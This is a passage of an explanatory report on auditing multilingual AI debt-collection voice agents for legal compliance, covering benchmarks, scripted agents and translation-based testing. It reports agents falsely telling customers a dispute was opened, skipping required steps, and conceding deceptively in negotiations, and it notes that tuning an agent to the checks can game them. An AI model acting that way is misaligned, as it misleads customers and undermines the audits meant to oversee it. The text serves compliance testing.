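Here the reviewer considers the whole conversation and judges what a reasonable customer from that language group would believe at the end. To make this a pass-or-fail check, the auditor can first list the beliefs that matter: how much the customer owes, what happens if she does not pay, and what she can do if she disagrees. The conversation fails if it would probably leave a significant minority of such customers with a false belief about any of these.

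### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a duty a rule if it fixes in advance what counts as a breach, and a standard if someone has to judge each case afterwards. Checks on required statements, order and forbidden statements resemble rules, so reviewers who have the facts should nearly always agree on them. Checks on requests fall in between, because a collector has to respect what it "knows or should know", and deciding what it should know takes judgement. The check on overall impression applies a standard.

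The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a section of Regulation F, combines specific bans, such as the one on obscene language, with a "general standard" against any conduct whose natural consequence is harassment. In one of its examples, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in seven days and sends several unsolicited emails. The calls stay within the limit, so an auditor who only counted calls would pass this collector, even though the calls and emails together probably amount to harassment.

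A list of words is a simple substitute for a legal standard. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models with Applications to the Financial Services*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), from the card company Discover, proposed recognising possible UDAAP cases by English keywords in what customers say, including "unfair", "tricked", "cheated" and "misled". They used this approach for experiments on how a small language model works, and had not built a monitoring system from it or used customer data.

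Such a list would find some angry customers but miss the most successful deceptions, because a customer who believes a false balance has no reason to say she was misled. A translated list would have the same problem and would also miss local idioms. A Mexican customer who feels cheated may say *me vieron la cara*, literally "they saw my face", which no translation of "cheated" would match.

### Duties that no transcript can show

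The best-known example is the presumption against more than seven calls in seven days. A transcript covers one call, so this check needs the call log. Under the CFPB's commentary, a call counts even if the phone rings unanswered or voicemail picks up, so a company that logs only conversations cannot run the check. A call doesn't count if the collector gets a busy signal or the number is out of service.

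The presumption can fail in either direction. Seven calls on a single day are within the limit, but they may still help prove an intent to harass. An eighth call may be lawful if the collector had to make it to comply with another law. The auditor should treat the count as a strong signal and review cases on both sides of the limit.

Several other duties also depend on records:

- **Calling hours.** If a customer has an East Coast phone number and a West Coast address, the collector is safe only between 11 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time, when the hour is acceptable in both places. The check needs every location on file.
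- **Payments.** A customer with two debts may dispute one and make a single payment. Regulation F forbids the collector to apply any of it to the disputed debt, and only the payment ledger shows where the money went.
- **Credit reports.** Reports sent weeks later show whether the collector passed on the dispute.

A customer's language can affect the call logs even though they contain no conversation. If the dialling software redials whenever a call ends without a result, and the agent fails to understand Vietnamese speakers more often than other customers, Vietnamese speakers will get more calls. That alone is reason enough to break down the logs by language.

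### A first call about $1,240

Suppose a collection agency's voice agent calls Ana Rivera on a Monday about a credit card debt. The call is in Spanish and is the agency's first contact with her. The account record shows $1,240, and the creditor has no plan to sue. During the call she disputes the debt and says she can't talk *por las tardes*, in the afternoons. The duties in the table come from Regulation F, as printed in the eCFR.

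| Duty | Evidence | Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first-call disclosure in the language of the call | Recording, contact history | Did the agent give both parts in Spanish? | *Llamamos para cobrar una deuda, y usaremos la información que nos dé para ese fin* | The agent gives the first part in Spanish and the second in English |
| Do not discuss the debt with most other people | Recording, name on the account | Did the agent confirm who was speaking before it mentioned a debt? | She gives her full name, then the agent explains the call | *Llamo por la deuda de Ana Rivera*, said to whoever picked up |
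| Do not misstate the amount | Recording, account record | Does every amount match the record? | *Mil doscientos cuarenta dólares* | *Doce mil cuatrocientos dólares* ($12,400) |
| Do not threaten a step that nobody intends or may lawfully take | Recording, creditor's plans, age of the debt | Did the agent avoid threatening a lawsuit or arrest? | *Hay varias formas de pagar* ("there are several ways to pay") | *La vamos a demandar* ("we are going to sue you") |
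| Do not report a disputed debt without the dispute | Recording, account record, later credit reports | After *esa deuda no es mía*, did the agent record a dispute? | The record shows the dispute when the call ends | The agent answers *ya lo anoté* ("I've noted it"), but the record is unchanged |
| Do not call at a time known to be inconvenient | Recording, call log | Did later calls avoid the hours she ruled out? | The agent asks which hours she means, and the next call is at 10 a.m. | The system stores noon to 5 p.m. and calls at 6 p.m. |
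| Do not call repeatedly in order to harass | Call log | Did the calls stay within both limits? | The next call is the following Monday | The next call is on Thursday, without her consent |
| Send the notice of the debt within five days, unless the call gave all its contents | Mail or email log | Did the notice go out by Saturday? | The notice goes out on Wednesday | The notice goes out the following Monday |
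| Do not mislead | Whole recording, account record | Would a Spanish speaker come away with true beliefs about the debt and her choices? | She would know that she can dispute the debt in writing and need not pay first | Every sentence is true, but the agent meets her dispute with three requests to pay today, and she would think she has to pay first |

Translation can change which hours are recorded as inconvenient. The Spanish word *tarde* usually covers the time until dark, well past the end of an English-speaking office's afternoon, so a system that stores it as "afternoon" may store the wrong hours.

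An agent can fail a check without breaking the law. If it mentions the debt too early but Ms. Rivera herself has answered, it has not revealed the debt to a third party. The same is true if her husband answers, because this part of Regulation F counts a spouse as the consumer. The unrecorded dispute is not yet a violation either. Both checks are still worth keeping because they catch the error before it harms anyone, but the auditor should report these failures as risks.

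### Phase-level evaluation

The checks in the table are separate, but a company may also want one verdict for the whole call. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to reach one in *All Required, In Order*. They developed it for healthcare, where an agent may have to confirm a patient's identity before discussing insurance. They criticize the common practice of scoring each reply separately, because an agent can then score well for accurate answers it gave too soon.

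Their method divides a conversation into phases, each corresponding to one obligation. For every phase, the evaluator records the turn where it first started (*s*), the turn where it was first validly complete (*e*), a verdict of 1 or 0, and a passage that supports the verdict. The call then has to meet two conditions:

- **Coverage:** every phase that the conversation required has a verdict of 1.
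- **OrderSafe:** for each pair of phases marked as safety-critical, the earlier phase finished before the later one started, so *e* of the earlier is less than *s* of the later. A pair also passes if the later phase never started.

The call succeeds only if it meets both the coverage and OrderSafe conditions. Suppose Ms. Rivera confirms her identity at turn 6, but the agent mentioned the debt at turn 4. Even with perfect coverage, the call fails OrderSafe because 6 is not less than 4. The evaluator keeps the earliest start, here turn 4, so the agent cannot repair the mistake by confirming her identity and starting again.

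The paper applies the method to two conversations. The first, a staged medical interview in English with medical professionals playing both doctor and patient, passed. In the second, an AI agent from the authors' own deployment called an insurer to check a patient's benefits. The agent completed every required phase but failed on order, because it raised the patient's coverage at turn 42, before it finished giving identity details at turn 52.

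This failure looks fairly harmless. The insurer's representative didn't confirm the coverage until turn 81, long after the identity check, so the agent had only asked too early. But a debt collector's agent already has the private information, and raising the subject can reveal it.

The insurance call contains a second failure to follow the required order, which the paper counts as a pass. The agent had to finish checking whether the insurer covered two drugs before asking about restrictions on them, but the paper's figures show that the questions about restrictions began at turn 90 and the coverage check ended at turn 99. The agent seems to have dealt with one drug at a time, which is sensible. The remedy is to give each drug its own set of phases. An auditor of a debt collector would need to do the same for a customer with two debts.

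Two conversations are enough to show that the method can be applied, but not how often its verdicts are right, and neither tests it in a second language. Kulkarni and colleagues, who work at two AI companies, report high agreement between reviewers after practice on two or three calls, but give few details. The method is most useful for checking required statements and order. It would miss a false threat in the middle of an otherwise complete call unless someone added a phase to catch it.

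The audit saves labour by using simple rules for clear cases and an LLM judge for ambiguous phases. The judge's reliability needs to be tested separately in each language. A company could also give the agent the same phases as a machine-readable procedure, though such procedures have their own defects.

### Reaching a person within 15 minutes

California has created a duty that suits testing in many languages because compliance depends mostly on elapsed time. Assembly Bill 1609, signed on September 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve customers living in California.

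The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), is less strict than a flat 15-minute limit. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". The business must then make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes of the request or to give a specific appointment within one business day. After connection, it must also try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

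A tester can ask for a person in each language the agent speaks, using several wordings. In Spanish that might be *quiero hablar con una persona*, and in Vietnamese *tôi muốn nói chuyện với người thật* ("I want to talk to a real person"). The time runs from the request, so if the agent takes six minutes to understand the Vietnamese version, only nine of the fifteen are left. A test on a copy of the agent can show whether it recognised the request, but the auditor needs the live line or its queue records to measure the wait.

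The law also forbids a covered business from representing its chatbot as human. A tester can ask the agent in each language whether it is a person, and the agent fails if it answers "yes".

Even this duty contains a standard. A business shows good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a single 17-minute wait is not automatically a violation. A pattern is stronger evidence. If English speakers nearly always reach someone in time and Vietnamese speakers seldom do, the company will have trouble showing that its standards were reasonable for both.

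The statute does not mention language. A company might argue that a Vietnamese request is not "commonly understood" on an English-only line, but the argument is weak if its conversational agent has been speaking Vietnamese. It is also unclear whether an employee who speaks only English would satisfy the statute. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, and someone who cannot talk to the customer arguably provides neither. Until a court or the state's attorney general settles the point, an audit could report both the time to reach any person and the time to reach one who speaks the customer's language.

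Large banks and lenders are likely to be covered when their agents service accounts. An outside debt collector probably isn't, even if it is big enough, because the law concerns service related to goods and services that customers pay for, and a debtor buys nothing from the collector. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

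### Literal compliance and misled customers

An agent may pass nearly every check and still mislead people. For example, it could recite the disclosure in correct Spanish, state the right balance and make no threats, but steer every answer back to paying today, so that the customer hangs up believing she has lost her chance to object. The problem could get worse if a company uses the checks to tune its agent, because the agent will improve at whatever the checks measure.

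The law already addresses some of this. While the customer still has time to dispute the debt in writing, Regulation F bans any collection activity that "overshadows" her right to do so, even if the notice was complete. An audit that doesn't check the overall impression would miss that violation. But adding the check doesn't fully answer the critics, because it relies on a reviewer's guess about what customers would believe.

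Auditors can replace some guesswork with evidence by testing comprehension. FTC staff (2012) drew on their own mortgage disclosure research when they advised the CFPB on the value of controlled quantitative testing. The same approach could work for a call. The auditor would recruit Spanish speakers, randomly assign each to hear one of two versions, and ask what they would have to do to stop the collection. If 40 of 100 who hear one version think they must pay first, compared with 10 of 100 who hear the other, the difference between the versions is almost certainly the cause.

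Comprehension tests have weaknesses. A volunteer who listens calmly to a recording may understand more than someone who answers a collector's call at work. No statute sets a passing score, and English speakers misunderstand disclosures too, so the auditor needs an English group for comparison. It may also be hard to recruit enough speakers of smaller languages. And because the agent composes new sentences on every call, a result applies to the wording tested and is weaker evidence about the wording of the next call.

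The findings are most useful for writing better checks. If listeners misunderstand mainly when a request for payment directly follows a dispute, the auditor can add a check that the agent explains how to dispute in writing before it asks for money again. Regulation F does not prescribe that order, so failing the check would breach company policy rather than the regulation. Reviewers could test for it in every language without guessing what the customer believed.

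## Where scripted compliance breaks down

A company can control what its agent says in three main ways. It can write the whole conversation in advance as a decision tree. It can give a language model a written policy and let the model choose its own words. Or it can let a model decide what to do next but restrict it to sentences the company has approved. Each design prevents some violations but not others.

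| | Fixed decision tree | Free wording under a written policy | Approved sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | The company, in advance | The model, during the call | The company, in advance |
| What picks the next step | Keywords and fixed rules | The model | The model, within a fixed procedure |
| What a reviewer can read before launch | Every path | The policy, but not the replies | Every sentence, but not every choice |
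| Typical failure | It does not recognise what the customer wants | It skips a step or says something false | It picks the wrong sentence or has none that fits |
| What a new language needs | New keywords and new replies | Often nothing, so an agent may start using one unnoticed | A new set of approved sentences |

### Fixed decision trees

A decision tree sorts everything the customer says into a fixed set of intents, such as "make a payment" or "dispute a charge", and each intent leads to a stored reply. Early debt collection systems were often even simpler. According to *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), they mainly delivered notices in a fixed format and could not negotiate.

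The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) described what happened when customers departed from a chatbot's script. The ten largest US banks all used chatbots at the time, and about 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry relied on preset replies.

Some chatbots missed disputes because only certain words or sentence patterns triggered the dispute process. The CFPB noted that human staff who follow a strict script can have the same problem. Even a chatbot that recognised a dispute might only repeat the account information the customer was challenging.

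Other customers got stuck in what the CFPB called "doom loops". One person had received a collection notice for a debt they denied owing, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. The designers had apparently assumed that anyone asking about a debt would be an existing customer.

In a study, the CFPB compared a chatbot with limited syntax to a command line, where customers have to know the correct phrase to get what they need. It said this was a particular problem for people with limited English proficiency. But it gave no failure rates by language, and its examples came from complaints, which cannot show how often a chatbot fails. The CFPB also stated that the study imposed no obligations, so it is evidence of harm but not a source of law.

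*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) gives technical reasons for this brittleness. The software that sorts customers' remarks into intents needs labelled examples of every intent, and it treats every remark as belonging to one of them. Speech recognition errors make the sorting worse. A company that adds Spanish will probably need new examples for every intent, and a tree that only looks for *disputa* will miss *eso ya lo pagué* ("I already paid that").

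Language models have largely removed the need for exact phrases, and a current model should have little trouble with *eso ya lo pagué*. But newer agents can still understand a request and fail to do what they promise. In another complaint from the CFPB's study, a chat agent promised to open a dispute and told the customer that a credit would arrive within 48 hours. No dispute appeared. A second agent confirmed that the first had never opened one and promised to do it, but 48 hours later there was still no dispute. Both agents had understood the request, though the complaint doesn't make clear whether they were people or software.

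### Free wording under a written policy

In the second design, the company describes its rules in ordinary language and the model works out how to apply them. Researchers test such agents with simulated customers, usually played by another language model. One widely used test, τ²-bench, covers an airline, a shop and a phone company. An agent succeeds at a task only if it leaves the records in the right state and its statements to the customer pass the test's checks.

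#### The same task, several times

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, so researchers report the share of tasks that succeed on all four attempts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes this as the benchmark's worst-case reliability score. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) measured it for GPT 5.4 with and without a guide they built to keep the agent on course.

| Company | Average success per attempt | All four attempts succeed | All four succeed, with the guide |
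|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64% | 46% | 62% |
| Shop (114 tasks) | 80% | 60% | 61% |
| Phone company (114 tasks) | 38% | 19% | 61% |

The agent succeeded four times in a row on 46% of the airline tasks. If every task had the same 64% chance of success on each independent attempt, that figure would be only about 17% (0.64 to the fourth power), so the failures cluster in certain tasks. The agent gets some tasks right nearly every time, others hardly ever, and a third group only sometimes. A single clean test call in Spanish therefore doesn't show whether the agent handles that situation reliably.

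Voice agents show a similar drop. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice systems through 213 scenarios five times each. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the right records, stay faithful to the policy and the facts, and pronounce details such as amounts and codes correctly. The system with the best average passed 50% of its conversations, but its estimated chance of passing a scenario five times in a row was 22%.

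#### Right decisions, missing steps

More recent models do better, but many still leave out steps. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 132 customer service cases with written policies. An agent completed a case only if it made every required look-up before deciding, reached the right decision, carried it out, verified identity where necessary and ended the case as the policy required.

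Deng and colleagues compared 14 of the models in the most detail. Twelve made the right decision in 91% to 97% of conversations. Completion varied much more, from 23% for MiniMax M3, which ran with its reasoning mode off, to 94% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For most models, the most common failure was reaching the right decision without following the required process. In two thirds of these cases the agent never made a required look-up, and in another 27% it made the look-up only after deciding. It nearly always skipped a look-up that could not change the answer, such as the customer's membership tier, and rarely skipped the identity check.

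This pattern matters for compliance because the law requires some steps that do not affect the answer, such as New York City's question about language preference. An agent already speaking fluent Spanish could easily skip that question. Although a late membership check probably harms nobody, an agent that checks identity late may already have revealed the debt.

The customer's behaviour also affected whether the agent finished the process. In 34 of the cases, the policy required the agent to escalate to a manager. After a refusal, this meant taking a callback number and notifying the manager. When the simulated customer gave up as soon as the agent refused, the share of these cases that ended wrongly rose from 0.7% to 25%. A customer who struggles to follow the agent because of the language may well give up early too, and in the records this could look like lost interest.

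Customers can't be relied on to notice these failures. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested 14 voice agent configurations under an energy company's policies, and the agents completed 17% to 45% of the calls. They failed more often at changing accounts than at verifying callers. The simulated callers often accepted a wrong outcome. The researchers work for the company that makes the simulation software, so they have some interest in showing that agents need testing. Still, the finding about callers fits the CFPB complaint, in which the customer believed for days that a dispute was open.

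Unscripted agents can also concede too much in debt collection. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 models in debt negotiations and found that they often did so to reach a superficial agreement. Offering a debtor a generous discount isn't illegal, but it could well be deceptive if the creditor refuses to honour it.

All these tests measure compliance with company policies, few of which resemble consumer protection law. The results are good evidence that agents miss written steps, but they do not give a violation rate for any legal duty.

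#### A second model as a guide

Kang and colleagues' guide turns the policy into a map of required steps. Before each reply, a second model compares the conversation with the map and prompts the agent to take the first step still missing. If the agent tries to change an account too soon, the software blocks the change once and sends a correction.

The guide helped most with the phone company, where about half of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps. A debt collection call also depends on order, so this result is probably the most relevant of the three. But the guide doesn't guarantee compliance. If the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the change, the software accepts it.

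Giving the agent the same map without the second model was much less effective. On a smaller set of phone company tasks, the share that succeeded four times rose from 25% to only 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full guide. For the shop, it fell from 57.5% to 35%. *Beyond IVR* (2026) likewise found that agents followed procedures more reliably when the workflow's structure guided their prompts than with one unchanging prompt. A company may therefore gain little by adding another paragraph to the agent's instructions after a missed disclosure.

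#### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* established

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but Air Canada did not allow that.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. *A Word of Caution*, a summary by the law firm McMillan, explains that the airline owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. The tribunal also held that a customer need not check one part of a website against another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, according to Business Law Today, which notes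 that this was not a court decision.

McMillan points out that the ruling, often cited as a warning about AI, leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) presents the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but the chatbot may have been displaying a stored sentence that was wrong.

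*Moffatt* therefore supports the narrow point that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. The decision is not binding in the United States, where the ban on deception leads to a similar result. It also isn't evidence that language models make more mistakes than decision trees. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues cite it as one reason not to let an agent compose its own sentences, but a company that approves a false sentence would be just as exposed to liability.

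### Approved sentences only

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues at the Bangkok company Amity published their alternative in October 2026, a Thai voice agent that calls people about debts. A language model interprets what the customer says and chooses the next step, but it does not write any sentences.

Thai law resembles the American rules. If a collector reaches someone other than the debtor, it may ask only where to contact the debtor and may not reveal the debt. The collector must tell the debtor its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. The law also limits calling hours and forbids threats.

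Each creditor adds its own steps, such as a limit on how many times the agent may ask for payment. The researchers wanted to train one model that could follow procedures that were not in its training data. The model also had to be small, because their clients keep customer data on their own premises and have to run it on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

#### One document with four uses

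The researchers describe each creditor's procedure in one structured document, which they call FlowSpec. A typical one has 15 stages, 7 tools, 35 constraints and 57 approved sentences. Software uses the same document in four ways:

- **Instruction.** It produces the text that tells the model how to conduct the call.
- **Tools.** It determines which tools the agent has and when it may use them.
- **Training.** It generates example conversations that follow the procedure.
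- **Tests.** It supplies the steps and outcomes that count as correct.

On each turn, the model either calls a tool or gives the numbers of one or more approved sentences. The software looks up those sentences, fills in details such as the amount from its own records, and speaks them. The document can also set an enforceable order of steps. In one example, the caller must confirm their name before the agent can look up the account, and the agent must look up the account before it states the balance.

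A scripted agent chooses its sentences from a fixed list, so the company's lawyers can read everything it might say. They can leave forbidden statements off the list, but the agent still has to choose the required disclosures. It may choose the wrong sentence or use the right one at the wrong time.

#### Training and results

The researchers started with eight basic procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls such as appointment reminders. They generated 340 variations by changing features such as tool names, identity checks and limits on payment requests. They set aside one whole family of procedures so that the model could not pass the tests by recognising a procedure similar to one it had trained on.

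The 297 procedures in the other seven families yielded 2,506 training conversations. A program wrote the agent's side of each by following the procedure, so every example took the prescribed path. It also renumbered and shuffled the approved sentences for each conversation, because the model might otherwise have learned that sentence 12 was always the greeting instead of reading the list.

The model had 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers tested it on 43 scenarios from four new procedures, three of them for debt collection. It passed 15 scenarios before training and 40 after, including the original 15.

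Each scenario has two kinds of checks, which differ in where the right answer comes from. A **documented check** depends on the procedure, for example whether the agent called the required tools and recorded the right outcome at the end. A **grounded check** depends on the conversation, for example whether the payment date the agent entered matches what the customer said.

| | Procedures related to the training set | Procedure from the withheld family |
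|---|---|---|
| Scenarios passed | 7 of 22, then 22 of 22 | 8 of 21, then 18 of 21 |
| Documented checks passed | 71%, then 100% | 67%, then 93% |
| Grounded checks passed | 97%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |

The untrained model already correctly used what customers said. Its main weakness was in following the procedure, much as it was for the larger models that Deng and colleagues tested.

The high scores on grounded checks warrant some caution, particularly in an audit across languages. The simulated customers followed paths already in the procedure, and the model received text instead of speech. Real customers mumble, change the subject and mix languages. If an agent performs worse in Vietnamese than in English, much of the difference could come from misunderstanding customers, and these tests made customers unusually easy to understand.

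A larger, untrained model with 27 billion parameters passed 37 of the 43 scenarios, three fewer than the trained model. That gap is too small to show that training helps more than size, especially since two runs of the same model on 21 scenarios gave 8 and 9 passes. The larger model didn't fit on the clients' chip at the usual precision, but a company with better hardware might get most of the benefit without any training. The study also didn't compare approved sentences with free wording, so we can't tell how much requiring approved sentences contributed to the result.

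#### Why software could check only 8 of 35 constraints

The stages of the procedure control the main course of the call, and constraints cover rules that don't fit into that sequence. The typical procedure has 35 constraints, of which software could check only 8.

A program can check a constraint only if someone expresses it in one of eleven standard forms, such as "no more than this many times", "once per call" or "never after this event". A limit of two payment requests fits easily because software can count them, but a rule against pressing a distressed customer would not, because someone first has to decide what counts as distress and pressing. The model received the other 27 constraints as ordinary sentences, and no program checked whether it obeyed them.

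The 40 passes don't directly measure compliance with the 27 legal constraints that software did not check. The agent may still have met them, since the approved list already excludes threats and the order of stages covers much of the rest. The constraints that software did check were easy, since even the untrained model satisfied all but two of 222 instances.

People also find such rules hard to apply. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human reviewers agreed on whether an agent had followed its policy only 65% to 74% of the time. The paper recommends turning each policy clause into something that can be checked against individual events and setting aside the parts that need interpretation. FlowSpec divides the constraints this way, and most of them turned out to need interpretation.

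#### The defects that the tests missed

Besides scoring the model, the researchers audited the procedures and the tests derived from them, and found 11 defects. The tests had exposed eight of these, including a serious one. In about 1% of the conversations generated as training data, the agent told an unverified caller the balance, which Thai law forbids, so the model was partly being trained to break the law.

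The tests missed the other three:

- In three procedures, a silent customer led to a successful outcome.
- In three procedures, data fields doubled as scratch space.
- In 441 of 970 recorded calls, the software wrote its internal notes into a field meant for customers.

The tests missed these defects because the tests and the training examples came from the same document. If that document defines silence as success, the training examples record success after silence, the model learns to do the same, and the test marks it correct. The **test oracle**, the means of deciding whether behaviour was right, therefore contained the same mistake as the agent.

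Counting silence as success could seriously distort comparisons between languages. A customer who doesn't understand the agent may say nothing, and the company's records would then show a success. If this happened more often in one language, that language would appear to have better results.

An auditor should base the checks on the law rather than on the company's script or the tests that came with it. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues acknowledge that following FlowSpec is not the same as obeying the law. FlowSpec contains one creditor's reading of the law, and the agent does not control when or how often the system calls.

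### What a script cannot settle in another language

Approved sentences work best when the company knows what each sentence means, how it sounds with real names and amounts filled in, and whether the customer heard it. A company that has checked these things in English has to check them again in every other language.

#### Each sentence needs its own review

Translating a list of 57 sentences into Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Korean produces 285 translations. Each one needs a reviewer who knows both the language and the law, and if the company changes one English sentence, its five translations need to be reviewed again. The largest list in the Thai study had 104 sentences.

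Approval of an English script doesn't cover its translation, which can have a legal meaning the original lacked. A collector might call its last request for payment a "final demand". A careless translator could write *demanda final*, but in legal Spanish *demanda* means a lawsuit. The customer would think the collector is suing her, and if no one intends to sue, the wording may be an unlawful threat. *Último aviso de pago* ("final payment notice") avoids the problem.

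Reviewers also need to read sentences in the combinations the agent is likely to use, since "you can pay today" is harmless alone but can mislead right after a dispute. In a language with more ways to make a request politely, a reviewer could easily judge the tone of one sentence correctly and miss the pressure that builds over several.

Some customers will ask for something that no scripted sentence covers. An agent that writes its own replies might invent an answer, while one limited to a script has to pick the nearest sentence or pass the call to a person. If it keeps picking the nearest sentence, the customer is back in the loop the CFPB described, even if the agent understood the request. This is more likely to happen to customers who don't speak English if the company translates only the most common sentences.

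A fixed list of approved sentences keeps the agent from improvising an unreviewed disclosure when a customer switches to a language the list doesn't cover, such as Tagalog. The company could still approve a few Tagalog sentences to explain which languages it offers and how to reach an interpreter.

#### Names and amounts can break a sentence

The software in the Thai study uses the company's records to fill gaps in approved sentences. Its tests check that no gap remains empty, but not that the finished sentence is correct.

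In some languages, the form of a number or currency word can depend on the word next to it. "Dollar" has two forms in English, but Russian uses *dollar* after 21, *dollara* after 22 and *dollarov* after 25. In Spanish, 21 is *veintiuno* when counting but *veintiún* before *dólares*. Most listeners would forgive a wrong form, but a misread number is more serious. Many Spanish-speaking countries use a comma for decimals, so a synthetic voice with the wrong regional setting might read "$1,240" as a little over one dollar.

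A script that addresses customers by title can use the wrong one. The Spanish for "Am I speaking with Mr. Rivera?" includes *el señor*, which is wrong for Ana Rivera, and the account record may not state her gender. Asking *¿hablo con Ana Rivera?* avoids the problem because it uses no title.

It is harder to avoid guessing a customer's sex and age in Vietnamese, because speakers usually address each other with words that depend on sex and relative age. *Anh* is for a man and *chị* for a woman of about the speaker's age or somewhat older, while *bà* is for an old woman. These words go before the given name, so a customer named Nguyễn Thị Lan is *chị Lan*. A template built for English would probably use the surname and produce *chị Nguyễn*, which sounds odd and fits many other people. Thai is easier because the polite title *khun* goes before anyone's given name, regardless of sex. A script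 that works well in Thai could therefore still fail in Vietnamese.

Bad grammar or the wrong title seldom breaks the law by itself. But a person who hears the wrong title may reasonably think the call is a scam or meant for someone else, and hang up before hearing the disclosure. An auditor can look for these errors by testing every scripted sentence with a small set of values likely to cause them: amounts ending in 1, 2 and 5, a customer with two surnames, an elderly woman, and a record with no gender.

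#### The customer may talk over the disclosure

A voice agent may choose the right sentence but be interrupted before finishing it. People interrupt up to 25% of spoken dialogue systems' responses, according to a 2015 study cited in *SpokenUS* (2026). Most voice agents stop when they detect the customer's voice, and even a murmured "mm-hm" can stop them.

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested what 27 configurations of audio models said after an interruption, using 428 interruptions in English conversations with fixed procedures. After an "mm-hm", the agent was supposed to continue from the exact point where it had stopped. OpenAI's models did so only 7% to 31% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 models did so 13% to 32% of the time, compared with 62% to 68% for its older Gemini 2.5 models.

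Those figures overstate the legal risk because the test also failed agents that started the sentence again, which is tedious but lawful. The risk comes from agents that move on without finishing the disclosure. If the agent says *llamamos para cobrar una deuda* ("we are calling to collect a debt"), the customer murmurs *ajá*, and the agent goes straight to the balance, the customer never hears the second half of the required disclosure.

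A text log can hide this failure because it may contain the whole sentence the agent chose, including words it never spoke. The error is easier to miss when the agent uses a list of approved sentences, since the log shows the right number. The auditor has to listen to the recording or use software that records which words the customer could have heard.

If the agent keeps talking while the customer speaks, the recording will contain the full disclosure, but she may not have taken it in. Regulation F doesn't explain how to treat this case. A cautious company would have the agent repeat any part that the customer talked over.

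During a disclosure, a short response such as *sí* may only mean "I'm listening", but after "Can you pay $200 on Friday?" it may mean agreement. An agent that confuses the two could record a promise the customer never made. How often customers interrupt and how well agents handle it may also differ by language, so auditors can't rely on the English results for Spanish or Vietnamese.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that an auditor could adapt. In six turns of each call, the test software let the agent speak for one second, then played an interruption (such as a question about tolls), a listening noise (such as *ajá* or *sí*), or nothing. The agent was supposed to stop for the interruption and talk through the listening noise. The turns with nothing played showed how often the agent paused without being prompted.

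For a debt collection call in Spanish, the auditor could play *ajá* ("uh-huh") right after the agent says *deuda* ("debt") and fail the agent if it never gives the second half of the disclosure. Repeating the test in each language, with the sounds its speakers make when listening, would show whether the customer hears the whole approved sentence.

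## Testing by translation

Auditors usually test an agent in another language by translating an English test. If the agent passes in English and fails in Tagalog, it may handle Tagalog worse, or the translator may have changed what the customer asked for and so given the agent a different test.

### The method step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a debt collector's agent treats Tagalog speakers as lawfully as English speakers.

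1. Write the scenarios in English. Each one sets out what the customer knows and wants, what the account record contains and which checks apply. In one scenario, the customer has already paid the debt and wants the calls to her workplace to stop.
2. Translate the customer's part into Tagalog. The account record, the agent's settings and the checks stay the same.
3. Ask native speakers to review the translation. They look for wrong meanings and for sentences that nobody would say on the phone.
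4. Run the agent on both versions, with the same software in the same week, and more than once if the budget allows.
5. Grade every conversation with the same checks.
6. Compare the verdicts scenario by scenario. Both versions may pass, both may fail, or only one may fail.
7. Investigate every disagreement, including those where only the English version failed.

Translating a list of sentences is seldom enough, because the customer has to answer whatever the agent asks. When a language model plays the customer, the translator works on its instructions, which cover the facts, the goal and the manner of speaking. The exact words that trigger a legal duty are still worth scripting in each language. Otherwise the Tagalog caller might dispute the debt clearly on one call and vaguely on the next, and differences in the results would partly reflect the caller's wording rather than the agent's behavior.

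### The assumption behind the comparison

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They developed it for programs that lack a reliable test oracle because nobody can easily say what the right output is. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation, called a **metamorphic relation**. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of software that labels sentences as positive or negative, where replacing a word with a synonym should leave the label unchanged. As *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains, the outputs may have to stay the same or to change in a predictable way.

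For an audit, let *x* be an English scenario and *T*(*x*) its translation. Let *A*(*x*) be the conversation the agent has in that scenario, and let *V* be the verdict of one check, either pass or fail. The metamorphic relation is then:

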